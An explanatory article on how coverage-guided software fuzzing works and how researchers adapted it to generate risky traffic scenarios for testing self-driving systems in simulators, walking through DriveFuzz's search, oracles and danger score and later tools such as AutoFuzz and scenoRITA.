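# Fuzzing as a model for generating risky driving tests in simulation

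## What are fuzzing and simulated driving tests?

Fuzzing is an automated method of testing software. A tool called a fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. The method comes from computer security, where attackers and defenders use it to find programming mistakes that let an intruder in. Since about 2020, researchers have also applied it to self-driving software, with tools such as DriveFuzz. In these tests, the inputs are simulated traffic situations, and the failures are collisions and traffic violations.

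### Coverage-guided fuzzing

The earliest fuzzer, described in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), fed random characters to 88 standard UNIX programs. Roughly a quarter to a third of them crashed or hung, depending on the version of UNIX.

In that experiment, nothing about one run influenced the next input, even when a string got deep inside the program. A coverage-guided fuzzer instead keeps any input that makes the program run code it had not run before, and continues to modify that input. The best-known tool of this kind is AFL, which Michal Zalewski wrote at Google and released in November 2013. According to the University of Wisconsin course chapter *AFL*, its popular successor AFL++ branched off from it in 2017. LibFuzzer, part of the LLVM compiler project, works on the same principle but targets single functions of a software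 library.

The loop runs like this:

1. Choose a seed, that is, an input from which to start. The stock of seeds is the corpus. For an image-decoding library, the corpus might begin as a handful of small PNG and JPG files.
2. Mutate the seed: flip a bit, add a small number to a byte, delete a block, splice in a piece of another seed.
3. Run the program on the result, with a strict time limit.
4. Record which branches of the code ran.
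5. If any of them is new, add the input to the corpus. If none is, throw the input away.
6. If the program crashed, save the input that did it and report it. Return to step 1.

Step 4 needs some preparation. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old description of AFL that the project keeps but marks as outdated, explains how this works. While compiling the program, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point and gives each point a random number. When the program passes from one point to the next, the inserted code combines their numbers and adds one to a counter at the resulting position in a 64-kilobyte table. The table therefore records jumps between points, which gives the fuzzer more information than a list of points visited. For example, the paths A-B-C-D-E and A-B-D-C-E visit the same five points, but the second contains jumps that the first does not. AFL also compares the counts,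 but only roughly. A block that runs twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, while a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. The fuzzer can check the whole table in microseconds and needs no information about the program's purpose.

The same notes report a test of how much keeping the successful inputs helps, using GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a file. Starting from a dummy text file, mutation without feedback reached 265 distinct jumps in the code, while AFL's full method reached 2,597. The best input from the run without feedback contained the first four bytes of a valid list of edits. AFL assembled a working list with four separate parts, though it started with no example of the format. These results come from the tool's own documentation and cover a single program, so the tenfold difference is only an illustration.

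### A worked example

The arithmetic behind the loop is easiest to see in the running example from *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016), a tiny program that reads four bytes and fails only if they spell "bad!".

A byte can take 256 values, so four bytes give 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. A fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at once needs about that many tries on average.

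Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time and moves to the next only if the current one is correct, so each correct byte opens a new branch. Each mutation picks one of the four positions at random and writes a random byte there. If the first seed is "zzzz", a mutation makes progress only if it picks the first position (one chance in 4) and writes a "b" (one chance in 256), so the fuzzer needs about 1,024 tries to produce "bzzz". This input does not make the program fail, but it makes the program check the second byte for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps it as a seed and mutates it. The steps to "bazz", "badz" and "bad!" each take about 1,024 more tries. The total is about 4,096 tries, roughly a million times fewer than guessing. Many mutations spoil a byte that was already right, but this does no harm because the fuzzer mutates copies and keeps the good seed in the corpus.

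Guessing a word of *n* bytes takes about 256ⁿ tries, while the step-by-step search takes about 256*n*², which grows far more slowly as the word gets longer.

One assumption behind the example's 4,096 tries is that the fuzzer always works on its newest seed and moves on as soon as it finds a better one. The version of AFL that Böhme and colleagues studied in 2016 gave a seed about the same large number of mutations each time it was chosen. At 65,536 mutations a turn, the example would take about 262,000 tries. Their modified version, AFLFast, gives a seed few mutations at first and doubles the number each time the seed is chosen again, which brings the total back to about 4,000.

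The other assumption, which matters more, is that the program checks the input's bytes one at a time. If it compared all four in a single instruction, "badz" would open no more branches than "zzzz", and the fuzzer would have no reason to keep it. The documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer* describes a partial remedy, in which the tool intercepts comparison instructions and uses the values being compared to guide its mutations. Without such help, coverage can lead a fuzzer towards a failure only if the code has branches along the way.

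### Why fuzzers watch for crashes

The loop also needs a rule, called the oracle, for deciding whether a run counts as a failure. For ordinary fuzzers, the standard oracle is a crash, in which the operating system kills the program for doing something illegal, such as reading memory that does not belong to it.

A crash is a convenient sign of failure because testers can recognize it without specifying the correct output or even knowing what the program does. In their survey, *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) add that crashes are simple and fast to detect, since the operating system lets the fuzzer trap them without any change to the program under test. Miller and colleagues had already settled for this coarse standard in 1989, when they passed any program that ran to its end, whatever it had printed.

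The drawback is that some errors go undetected. Manès and colleagues give the example of a program that writes past the end of a block of memory and overwrites a pointer (a stored memory address). If the new value happens to be a valid address, the program may finish with a wrong result instead of crashing.

Hidden errors are usually exposed with sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler builds into a program to make it crash as soon as it does something unsafe. The most widely known, AddressSanitizer, keeps a map of which memory addresses are valid and checks it before the program reads or writes. It catches accesses beyond the end of a block and uses of memory that the program has already released. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) reported in *AddressSanitizer* that the tool slowed programs by 73% on average and had found over 300 unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. LLVM's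 current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, lists a typical slowdown of a factor of two. Other sanitizers detect uses of uninitialised memory, or operations such as division by zero whose result the programming language leaves undefined.

Even with this help, crashes reveal only some of a program's faults. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) planted 141,278 small artificial faults in seven programs and ran four fuzzers to find them. The best, AFL++, detected 28.3% of the faults whose code it reached, and 34.2% with AddressSanitizer switched on. Some planted faults don't change the program's behaviour, so no fuzzer could detect them all. But most of the missed faults that the researchers examined by hand did change the behaviour, in ways that would rarely cause a crash.

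This gap is the main problem for self-driving software, which can drive a car through a red light without causing a program error.

### What a driving system consists of

A driving system is the software that drives the vehicle, from sensing to steering and braking. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes the architecture that most developers teach and use, a chain of modules in which each works on the output of the ones before it.

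The car first senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Perception turns the raw data into a list of the objects around the car and also detects lane markings and traffic lights. A localization module estimates the car's position, largely by matching the laser measurements against a detailed map made in advance. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning computes a path that balances safety, speed and comfort, and control translates this path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

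A mistake early in the chain can cause a collision even when every later module works correctly. If perception misses a pedestrian, planning will compute a path that would be safe if the pedestrian weren't there.

Some newer systems drop this division. An end-to-end system is a single neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving actions, and most such networks learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 testers and researchers for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* and found that 80 worked on modular systems and 20 on end-to-end ones. They recruited people through personal contacts and addresses on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the split doesn't measure how common each type is on the road. In a modular system, testers can look for an error where the modules connect. A neural network runs nearly the same code whatever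 the camera shows, which is one reason code coverage is a poor guide for driving tests.

Academic tools usually need a complete driving system with publicly downloadable code. The most common choices are Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, maintained by a foundation whose members include Intel and Hitachi. Both aim to drive without a human ready to take over, at least within a limited area. In mid-2019, Apollo had about 324,000 lines of C and C++ code and Autoware about 164,000. Garcia and colleagues report that Apollo runs directly on real cars and that the US Department of Transportation chose Autoware for its reference development platform.

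Garcia and colleagues also sorted 499 bugs from the two projects by symptom. The symptoms included crashes and hangs, but also failing to stop in an emergency, drifting out of the lane, mishandling a traffic light and misjudging the distance to an obstacle. An ordinary fuzzer would detect only the crashes and hangs.

### The simulator and the scenario

Engineers can test one module by itself, for instance by giving the perception module altered photographs. Simulated driving tests usually exercise the whole driving system, which requires a simulator, a program that models the world around the car. The best known is CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic, which was also the most popular among the people Liao and colleagues surveyed. In the same survey, about 62% of academics used simulation platforms, while about 53% of industry practitioners focused on real-world tests.

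The simulator and the driving system form a closed loop. At each moment, the simulator computes where everything is and what the car's cameras and laser scanners would register. The driving system processes this artificial data as it would real sensor data and responds with steering, throttle and braking commands. The simulator applies the commands to a physics model of the car, moves the other road users, and computes the next set of sensor data. The driving system's actions therefore affect the data it receives next. If it brakes half a second late, for example, a pedestrian ahead appears closer in the images that follow. Playing back a recorded drive cannot reproduce this because the recording stays the same whatever the software does.

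Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) report in *SimFusion* that a single test takes tens of seconds to several minutes in detailed simulators such as CARLA. AFL, by contrast, often ran 80,000 inputs in about a minute on the machine that Böhme and colleagues used. Simpler simulators save time by leaving out the sensors, giving the driving system the exact position of every object, and moving the car by a simplified formula. In the experiments of Sorokin and colleagues, this made tests 1.8 to 4 times faster, but the same test sometimes passed in one kind of simulator and failed in the other. Simpler simulators also cannot reveal cases where the driving system would fail to notice someone, because it receives exact positions.

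The tester feeds this loop a scenario, which specifies the road and route, the other road users and their movements, the weather, and the state of the road surface. The car that the driving system controls is called the ego vehicle. In one simple scenario that Sorokin and colleagues use, the ego vehicle drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers describe each test: the ego vehicle's target speed, how near it is when the pedestrian starts to walk, and how fast the pedestrian walks. Another of their scenarios, a lane change on a highway, uses eleven numbers, including the number of lanes, the number of surrounding vehicles, and the moment at which another car cuts in. Changing any of these numbers creates a new test, much as flipping a bit in a file does.

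Simulated driving tests also need a different oracle. Sorokin and colleagues count a run as a failure when it involves a safety violation, such as a collision, a distance to another road user below a set minimum, or a critically short time-to-collision (the time until impact if both parties kept moving as they are). A driving oracle may also flag running a red light or getting stuck. Each of these events is a violation, and one bug, a defect in the software, can cause many of them. Unlike the crash oracle, nearly all of these checks depend on a decision someone made beforehand, such as how many metres is too close.

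## How does a driving fuzzer work, step by step?

*DriveFuzz* is a useful example to follow because it has a driving version of every part of the fuzzing loop. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022) presented it at a computer security conference and argued that an attacker could move objects near the car to exploit the bugs it found. Newer tools exist, but researchers still use DriveFuzz. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Bug2Scenario* to collect Autoware failures for their experiments.

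*Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) had already described the analogy behind it. In the slides for their conference talk, Kim and colleagues drew the usual fuzzing loop around a driving system, with question marks in place of code coverage and the program crash, the two parts that still needed concrete replacements. The table shows the replacements they chose, along with the other parts of the loop.

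| Part of the loop | Ordinary fuzzer, such as AFL | DriveFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Program under test | One program, for example an image decoder | A complete driving system connected to the CARLA simulator |
| Input | A file | A scenario: map, start and goal, other road users, puddles, weather |
| Seed | A small valid file | A start and a goal on an empty road in sunshine |
| Mutation | Flip a bit, delete a block | Add a car, pedestrian or puddle, then change its position, speed or size; change the weather |
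| Feedback | New jumps in the code | A score for how badly the car drove |
| Crash detector | The operating system, helped by sanitizers | A collision sensor, checks of traffic rules, and a timer for cars that stay stuck |
| Crash report | The input that crashed the program | The scenario, with a recording of the run that testers can replay |

DriveFuzz treats the driving system as a closed box. It sets up the scenario and records how the car moves, so it needs neither the source code nor the extra instructions that AFL inserts at every branch. The tool is about 2,300 lines of Python, nearly half of which only launch the simulator and the driving system and connect the two.

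Kim and colleagues used it to test Autoware and Behavior Agent, a simpler driving system that comes with CARLA. Behavior Agent plans a route, obeys traffic laws and tries to avoid collisions.

### Forty empty roads

Kim and colleagues created a corpus of 40 seeds, with eight missions for each of five kinds of road from CARLA's maps (city street, highway, interchange, intersection and roundabout). A mission is a starting position and a goal, which the tool draws at random from the map's list of valid positions. The seeds contain no other road users or puddles, and the weather is always sunny.

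Before fuzzing begins, the driving system drives each mission once as a dry run. If the run ends in a violation, the tool discards the mission and draws a new one. Any later violation should therefore come from something the fuzzer added. However, one of the bugs DriveFuzz found was that CARLA sometimes gave inconsistent results, so a clean dry run doesn't prove that the next run on the same route would also be clean.

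### The search

Starting from a seed, the search runs like this:

1. Add one new road user or puddle to the scenario, with randomly chosen properties.
2. Make a variant by mutating the new item or the weather.
3. Simulate the variant until the car reaches its goal or an oracle flags a violation.
4. If there was a violation, save a report and move on to the next seed.
5. If there was none, calculate a score for the driving.
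6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until a fixed number of variants have run. Keep the one with the worst driving and throw the others away.
7. Return to step 1 with the surviving variant. After a fixed number of cycles without a violation, give up on this seed and take the next.

In an example from the talk's slides, the fuzzer runs four variants of a seed in the first cycle. None leads to a violation, and they score 100, 100, 100 and 88, where a lower score means worse driving. Scores start at 100 in the slides and at zero in the paper's formula, and fall from there. The fuzzer keeps the variant that scored 88 and mutates it in the second cycle. The third new variant ends in a collision, so the fuzzer saves the recording and moves on from that seed.

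The number of cycles and the number of variants per cycle are settings. With five cycles of four variants, a seed would get at most 20 simulated drives, and the last drive would contain five added items.

The scenario therefore grows as the search goes on. AFL tries to trim each input to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged, according to AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach*, but DriveFuzz has no such step. If a collision occurs in the fifth cycle, the saved scenario may include a parked car and a puddle from earlier cycles that had nothing to do with the collision, and a person has to work out which items mattered.

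Two details of the published algorithm limit how closely the search can home in on a collision. First, only the newest item or the weather changes within a cycle. If the car misses a pedestrian added in the first cycle by half a metre, the next cycle adds something else instead of moving that pedestrian slightly to the left. Second, the algorithm compares scores only within a cycle, because it resets the worst score to zero at the start of each one. The car may therefore drive better in the test kept from the third cycle than in the one kept from the second.

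### Four mutation strategies

Each road user that DriveFuzz adds is a vehicle or a pedestrian that starts within a set distance of the ego vehicle. It has one of four behaviours: driving lawfully under CARLA's autopilot, carrying out a scripted series of manoeuvres such as lane changes, travelling in a straight line regardless of traffic, or standing still. Mutation can change its starting point, destination and speed, but not its behaviour or whether it is a vehicle or a pedestrian.

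A mutation strategy limits what the fuzzer may add, which lets testers put pressure on a particular part of the driving system:

- **Adversarial manoeuvres.** The fuzzer adds only road users that follow a script. A car might switch lanes and cut in front of the ego vehicle.
- **Congestion.** It adds only vehicles on autopilot, so the traffic gets denser but everyone in it obeys the law.
- **Entropy.** It adds only road users that stand still or move in a straight line without looking, such as a pedestrian who walks across the road against the rules.
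- **Instability.** It adds only puddles, which are invisible patches of low friction, like black ice. They test whether the control module can keep the car stable.

Testers can run one strategy by itself or let the fuzzer pick one at random for each round.

Each of the four strategies exposed the same 23 of the 33 new bugs that Kim and colleagues list. Of the other ten, the entropy strategy exposed four, adversarial manoeuvres three, instability two and congestion one. The large overlap makes sense because many of the 23 depend on the road rather than on other traffic. For example, Autoware misjudged its own position when it drove under a bridge, whatever the fuzzer had placed nearby. For bugs like these, the route matters more than the strategy, and DriveFuzz picks its routes at random before the search starts.

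### The oracles

While the car drives, DriveFuzz applies three oracles to every frame of the simulation.

The collision oracle uses a sensor attached to the ego vehicle that detects contact with any object. The infraction oracle compares the car's state with the traffic rules and flags speeding, leaving the lane and running a red light. Kim and colleagues chose these three infractions because speeding was involved in about 30% of fatal accidents in the United States in 2018, lane invasion in 8.5% and red-light running in 4%. The immobility oracle flags a car that has not moved for 60 seconds, unless it has a legitimate reason to stop, such as a red light. It covers cases the collision oracle would miss, such as a car that stops permanently in the middle of an intersection, where other vehicles may hit it.

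To check the oracles, Kim and colleagues caused violations on purpose. For instance, they disabled Autoware's traffic light detection to make it run red lights, and forced the steering to the left to make it leave its lane. They tested five kinds of violation, with 100 scenarios each. The oracles raised no false alarms and caught every violation except four lane invasions, which they missed because of a known problem in CARLA's lane sensor.

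The test checked whether the oracles detect an event, which is easier than deciding whether the event was a failure. To test the collision oracle, for example, the researchers had another vehicle drive into the ego vehicle from behind. The oracle correctly reported 100 collisions, though a human driver in the ego vehicle's place would rarely be blamed for such a crash. Kim and colleagues also note that crossing a yellow line is normally an infraction but can be the right choice when a stopped vehicle blocks the road. They therefore let testers adjust the oracles, and they save enough data for a person to review each case.

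Cao and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz on Autoware, of which 169 triggered at least one oracle. They checked these runs by hand, disagreed with DriveFuzz's labels on 13 and marked 19 as uncertain. Red-light violations appeared in 150 of the 169 runs, lane invasions in 76, collisions in 23 and stuck cars in 10, with many runs showing more than one of these.

### The score

Most runs end without a violation, so the fuzzer needs a way to choose among them. DriveFuzz does not use code coverage for this, because Kim and colleagues found that Autoware's coverage stopped rising early in a test while the car kept behaving in new ways. Instead, they used a danger score, called driving quality, based on the car's physical motion.

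The score starts at zero and goes down. DriveFuzz subtracts one for every frame of the simulation in which one of five events occurs:

| Event | Condition in that frame |
|---|---|
| Hard acceleration | The car speeds up at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration of gravity, about 9.8 m/s²) |
| Hard braking | The car slows down at 0.6 g or more |
| Hard turn | The steering angle is at least 20 degrees, and the car's sideways speed divided by that angle is at least 0.18 |
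| Oversteer | The rear tyres lose grip and the car turns more than it steers; an estimate of this between 0 and 1 reaches 0.4 |
| Understeer | The front tyres lose grip and the car turns less than it steers; the estimate reaches 0.4 |

Braking at 0.6 g stops a car from 60 miles per hour in less than five seconds. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has used thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 g to identify hard braking, and Kim and colleagues chose 0.6 g. They set the thresholds for turns, oversteer and understeer by trial.

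The sixth ingredient is distance. DriveFuzz tracks the gap between the ego vehicle and every other road user, and takes the smallest gap of the whole run, *d*. It then subtracts *c*/*d*, where *c* is a constant that the tester chooses. The whole formula is

score = −(*HA* + *HB* + *HT* + *OS* + *US* + *c*/*d*)

where the first five letters stand for the number of frames with hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turns, oversteer and understeer. The variant with the lowest score survives.

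Suppose *c* is 1 and two variants in the same cycle end without a violation. In the first, the car brakes hard for 20 frames and never comes closer than 2 metres to anyone, so the score is −(20 + 1/2) = −20.5. In the second, the car drives smoothly past a pedestrian with 0.25 metres to spare, so the score is −(0 + 1/0.25) = −4. The fuzzer keeps the first variant and throws away the second, although the second came much closer to a collision.

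With this value of *c*, the smooth drive would have to pass within about 5 centimetres of the pedestrian to beat the hard braking. In this example, the near miss beats the hard braking once *c* is above about 5.7. The right value also depends on the simulator's frame rate. The braking in the example lasts one second at 20 frames per second. At 40 frames per second, the same braking would count for 40 points, while the distance term would stay the same.

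Kim and colleagues justify counting harsh manoeuvres by citing US government reports that attribute 52% of fatal accidents with a known cause to reckless or clumsy driving, and by noting that insurers use hard braking and hard turns to set premiums. But this evidence is about human drivers. When a car cuts in, braking hard may be the right response for a driving system, yet it still counts as bad driving in the score.

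The case for scoring more than distance is stronger for failures that involve no other road user. In one bug that DriveFuzz found, the car slips on a puddle and Behavior Agent, which doesn't detect the slipping, keeps increasing the power to the wheels to reach its target speed. When the tyres leave the puddle and regain grip, the car lurches forward and loses control. With no other road user nearby, a score based only on distance, such as that of the earlier tool AV-Fuzzer, could not guide the search. The DriveFuzz score fell as the puddles caused more oversteer and hard acceleration, which led the fuzzer to the places where a puddle did the most harm.

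Some violations give no warning in either form. Kim and colleagues describe a fake curved lane painted on a straight road. A car that follows it smoothly onto the pavement scores well until it breaks the rules. They also acknowledge that the search can get stuck in a local optimum, where every small change improves the driving, and miss bugs that have little to do with the score.

### What DriveFuzz found

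After running the fuzzer for about a week, Kim and colleagues had traced the violations to 34 bugs, of which 33 were new. Autoware had 17 of the new ones, Behavior Agent had 13, and the CARLA simulator had three. In one simulator bug, the car hit a building because CARLA did not properly apply Autoware's steering commands. When the paper came out, developers had confirmed ten bugs, eight in Autoware and two in CARLA, but had not yet replied about the 13 in Behavior Agent.

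The figure of 34 is a count of causes, which Kim and colleagues identified by hand. DriveFuzz records all the messages that the modules exchange during a run. By replaying these messages, the researchers could check in turn whether the sensors had read the surroundings accurately, perception had interpreted the data correctly, planning had found a feasible path, and control had issued suitable commands. The planning module was responsible for 17 of the 30 bugs in the two driving systems.

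Of the 33 new bugs, 24 were logic errors, six were missing features, two were badly chosen settings and one was a mistake in a map. The researchers list every bug as something the car did, such as a collision, a lane invasion or a permanent stop, and none as a program crash.

Two bugs show what these errors look like in detail.

Bug 15 is in Autoware and results from two modules acting together. The car is turning at an intersection that a stationary object partly blocks. Perception detects the object correctly but measures its distance from the centre of the car, as if the car were a single point. This would be harmless if the planner corrected for the car's dimensions, but the planner also ignores them when it checks whether the path is clear. The car starts its turn because the path is clear for a point, and the edge of its bumper hits the object.

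Kim and colleagues placed the object at different distances from the car's starting position, and the car hit it only when it stood between 14.6 and 15.26 metres away, a window of 66 centimetres. The object's colour and shape and the weather made no difference. Only the entropy strategy found this bug, because only it adds stationary objects. A tester who checked perception and planning separately could easily have missed it.

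Bug 25, in Behavior Agent, is simpler. The planner is supposed to slow down and stop for obstacles ahead, but to save computation it checks only the lane that the car is in. This works on a straight road. When the car changes lanes or enters a roundabout, the vehicles it might hit are in the lane it is about to enter, and the planner does not check that lane until it is too late. All four strategies exposed the bug. Unlike bug 15, which has a narrow window, it needs only an obstacle in the lane that the car is crossing or joining.

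### Did the score help?

To test whether the score helps, Kim and colleagues ran DriveFuzz on Autoware with and without it. Both versions started from the same seed and ran for six hours, and the researchers repeated each test three times. The fuzzer found an average of 19 violations with the score and 10 when it mutated scenarios blindly without it.

This is evidence that the score leads to more violations, but the test was narrow. All 19 violations came from three bugs, numbers 12 to 14, in which Autoware fails to avoid vehicles that cut in front, come from the side or approach from behind. The researchers had also chosen a seed they knew would reveal bug 13. The experiment did not test whether the score helps to find new bugs, or whether it helps on the other 39 seeds. According to a slide in the talk, the fuzzer detected about twice as many bugs with the feedback, but the experiment counted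 violations.

Two of the three bugs also have little to do with how the ego vehicle drives. Autoware's planner considered only objects in front of the car, so it did not try to avoid a reckless vehicle coming from the side or from behind. Kim and colleagues classify this as a missing feature. A fuzzer that controls the reckless vehicle can fairly easily produce such collisions repeatedly.

### One survivor instead of a corpus

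DriveFuzz's loop is much like AFL's, but the two differ in which inputs they keep. AFL keeps every input that reaches something new, and according to AFL++ its corpus usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries, any of which the fuzzer may mutate later. DriveFuzz keeps one variant per cycle and deletes the rest, so its corpus never grows beyond the 40 seeds. DriveFuzz also moves on from a seed after the first violation.

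In the scoring example, AFL could have kept and mutated both the hard-braking run and the near miss if each had reached something new. DriveFuzz drops the near miss permanently, so if a slightly earlier pedestrian would have caused a collision, the fuzzer can find that collision only by generating a similar scenario again by chance. DriveFuzz also stops searching a route at the first violation. If the route has an easy failure, such as a red light that the car always runs, the search will tend to end there and miss rarer failures.

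Some earlier fuzzers kept a single input and improved it step by step, as DriveFuzz does within a seed. According to the AFL++ notes, this greedy method had no substantial advantage over mutation without feedback in AFL's own tests. The result does not transfer directly, since those tests measured how much of a program's code the fuzzer reached, and DriveFuzz did produce more violations with its score than without. A small search is also more practical. A simulated drive in DriveFuzz took about two and a half minutes on average, so a fuzzer that kept thousands of scenarios would never get to most of them.

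A later tool, ScenarioFuzz, partly returns to using a corpus. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dance of the ADS*, it puts a seed back in the queue after the seed leads to a violation, so that it can search the same place again. It drops seeds that it has already chosen too often, so that a few productive ones do not dominate. Unlike AFL, it returns only the original seed to the queue. It stores the mutated scenario that caused the violation in a separate library of failures and does not use it as a starting point.

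## What is mutated, and which mutated scenarios are fair tests?

AFL can flip any bit of an image file and still produce a fair test, because image files may come from anyone and a decoder should handle any bytes without crashing. Every input that crashes it reveals a bug. A mutated driving scenario, however, can be unfair. For example, a mutation might put a parked car two metres in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. Even with hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from that speed, so the collision shows nothing about the driving system.

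Whether a mutated scenario is a fair test depends on the oracle, the rule for deciding what counts as a failure. If the parked car caused a memory error in the planning module, the scenario would still have revealed a bug, because software should not crash on any input. A collision is evidence against the driving system only if the situation could arise on a road and a competent driver could have avoided hitting anything. Testers who look for collisions therefore have to decide which scenarios are reasonable.

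### Three levels of validity

A collision in a mutated scenario means little unless the simulator can load the file, the physics is possible, and the other road users behave in ways that occur in traffic.

| Level | A scenario that fails | What happens if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| The file loads | A car starts at a point off the map | The simulator rejects the scenario or hangs |
| The physics is possible | Two cars overlap at the start, or a pedestrian runs at 50 km/h | The run may end in a collision that no driver could avoid |
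| The behaviour is plausible in traffic | A car drives in circles at a junction | The run is pointless, or ends in a collision that only the other car's odd behaviour explains |

A scenario file that doesn't load mostly wastes time, but an unfair scenario that runs is worse because its collisions end up in the results alongside valid ones. Wang and colleagues found such scenarios in DriveFuzz, which places other road users at random. Some road users were in unreasonable positions, and others had destinations they couldn't reach, which confused their navigation.

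### How software fuzzers met the loading problem

If a fuzzer flips random bits in a C program's source code, nearly every result contains a syntax error. The compiler rejects it, and the fuzzer never tests the rest of the compiler. Structure-aware fuzzing avoids this by changing the parts of an input instead of its raw bytes. For example, each block of data in a PNG image carries a checksum, so a fuzzer that changes the image's width also recalculates the checksum.

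Grammar-based fuzzing builds inputs from rules, such as "an if-statement consists of a condition and a statement". *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) reports that researchers often use it for complex inputs, such as those for compilers and cloud services, and that fuzzing tends to work well without it on simpler formats such as images and audio.

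A grammar guarantees only the form of the input. A grammatical C program can still read past the end of an array, and the language doesn't define the result, so two correct compilers may produce programs that give different answers. Testers who compare the answers have to avoid such programs, though testers who only look for compiler crashes don't. Driving fuzzers, like the testers who compare answers, have to avoid inputs for which a bad result doesn't show a fault in the system being tested.

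### Using the simulator's interface as a grammar

Zhong and colleagues built AutoFuzz, a driving fuzzer whose grammar comes from the simulator's programming interface. The CARLA simulator, for example, provides functions for creating a pedestrian at a given point and setting the weather. AutoFuzz turns these functions into a template with four parts: the map, the ego vehicle, the other objects, and the background, meaning weather and road conditions. Testers can add a range for each value and constraints between values, such as limiting one vehicle's target speed to at most half of another's.

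The tester first picks a situation, such as "the ego vehicle turns right while the car ahead slows down", and describes it with a list of parameters. Zhong and colleagues used five situations from a US government list of common situations before crashes, with between 11 and 47 parameters each. AutoFuzz mutates the other road users and the background, but not the ego vehicle's route.

A small change to one parameter can determine whether a scenario ends in a collision. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of a leading car that hides them from the ego vehicle. When the leading car drives at 3 m/s, the ego vehicle sees the pedestrian too late and hits them. When the leading car drives at 4 m/s, the ego vehicle sees the pedestrian sooner and brakes in time. When the leading car drives at 2 m/s, the ego vehicle sees the pedestrian late but is moving slowly enough to stop.

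Each simulation took about 40 seconds, so AutoFuzz uses a small neural network to choose which scenarios to run. After each batch, it trains the network on all the runs so far to predict whether a scenario will cause a violation unlike the earlier ones. It then ranks the new candidates and keeps the most promising. If a kept candidate has a low predicted chance, AutoFuzz uses the network's gradient to adjust the candidate's parameters to raise the prediction.

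Such an adjustment can break a constraint. Suppose the second car's speed may be at most half the first's, and the current speeds are 10 and 4 m/s. If following the network's gradient means slowing the first car by 1 m/s and speeding up the second by 1 m/s, the resulting speeds of 9 and 5 m/s would break the rule. AutoFuzz requires the change itself to obey the rule, which guarantees that the new scenario does too. The nearest such change slows the first car by 0.4 m/s and the second by 0.2 m/s, giving 9.6 and 3.8 m/s. The second car now slows down, even though the gradient favored speeding it up.

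Zhong and colleagues compared AutoFuzz with four other search methods in CARLA, running each six times in four situations. AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best of the others. Two violations counted as distinct if at least a tenth of their parameters differed by a wide margin. In a test of Apollo in a different simulator, SVL, AutoFuzz found 76 distinct collisions in 240 simulations, compared with 51 for the best competing method and 16 for AV-Fuzzer.

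They also used the results to try to repair an end-to-end neural network that drives from camera images. For each of four situations, they took 200 collision scenarios and set half aside for testing. A simpler controller, which knows the exact position of everything, drove the other 100, and the researchers briefly trained the network on the controller's successful drives. The retrained network avoided a collision in 75 to 100 of the 100 test scenarios, depending on the situation. This shows that the failures were useful training data, but the test scenarios came from the same situations as the training ones and had all failed before, so the test could not detect new mistakes elsewhere.

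### Loading is not enough

Zhong and colleagues considered all the violations valid because AutoFuzz created the scenarios through CARLA's interface, and they also spot-checked 1,000 of them. But using the interface guarantees little more than that a scenario loads, and even a reasonable scenario can produce a false result if the simulator misbehaves.

Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023), in *SCENORITA*, reran AutoFuzz with Apollo and SVL and could not reproduce its results, a failure they blamed on the simulator. With simulated sensors, Apollo's detections of nearby objects flickered on and off because of a known incompatibility. When they bypassed the sensors and had SVL supply the positions directly, SVL left out the pedestrians, so Apollo could not avoid them. The only type of valid collision they then saw was another car driving into the ego vehicle after the ego vehicle had stopped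 to give way. Huai and colleagues were comparing AutoFuzz with their own tool, and their criticism concerns the Apollo results, not those from CARLA. Zhong and colleagues had themselves warned that some violations might come from the connection between simulator and controller.

### Letting every property change

Huai and colleagues' tool, scenoRITA, can mutate more of a scenario than AV-Fuzzer and AutoFuzz, in which the tester decides in advance where each road user goes. Huai and colleagues count 10 values that must be set by hand for each new type of scenario in AutoFuzz, plus 20 for each other road user, and none in scenoRITA.

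scenoRITA describes each road user with nine values: identification number, starting point, destination, length, width, height, speed, type (vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian) and whether it moves. A scenario contains 10 to 30 road users. scenoRITA can make new scenarios by swapping some values between two road users in the same scenario, changing a value at random, or adding or removing a road user.

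Swapping values freely between road users creates impossible ones. A pedestrian that swaps values with a car, for example, may end up running at 50 km/h. scenoRITA then replaces the speed with a random value between 4.5 and 10.5 km/h, which Huai and colleagues give as the average walking and running speeds. It finds routes with the same kind of path-finding algorithm that a driving system uses, and corrects the starting point and destination if no legal path connects them. This repair step lets scenoRITA vary so much without hand-drawn routes.

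In 12-hour runs on four maps of Californian streets, each repeated five times, scenoRITA recorded 5,617 violations by Apollo. Many were near copies, so the tool grouped similar ones, comparing collisions by the ego vehicle's position and speed, the side of the impact, and the other road user's type, size and speed. This left 1,146 distinct violations, of which only 62 were collisions and 565 were lane changes in which the car straddled two lanes for more than about five seconds. The rest were speeding, hard braking and fast acceleration.

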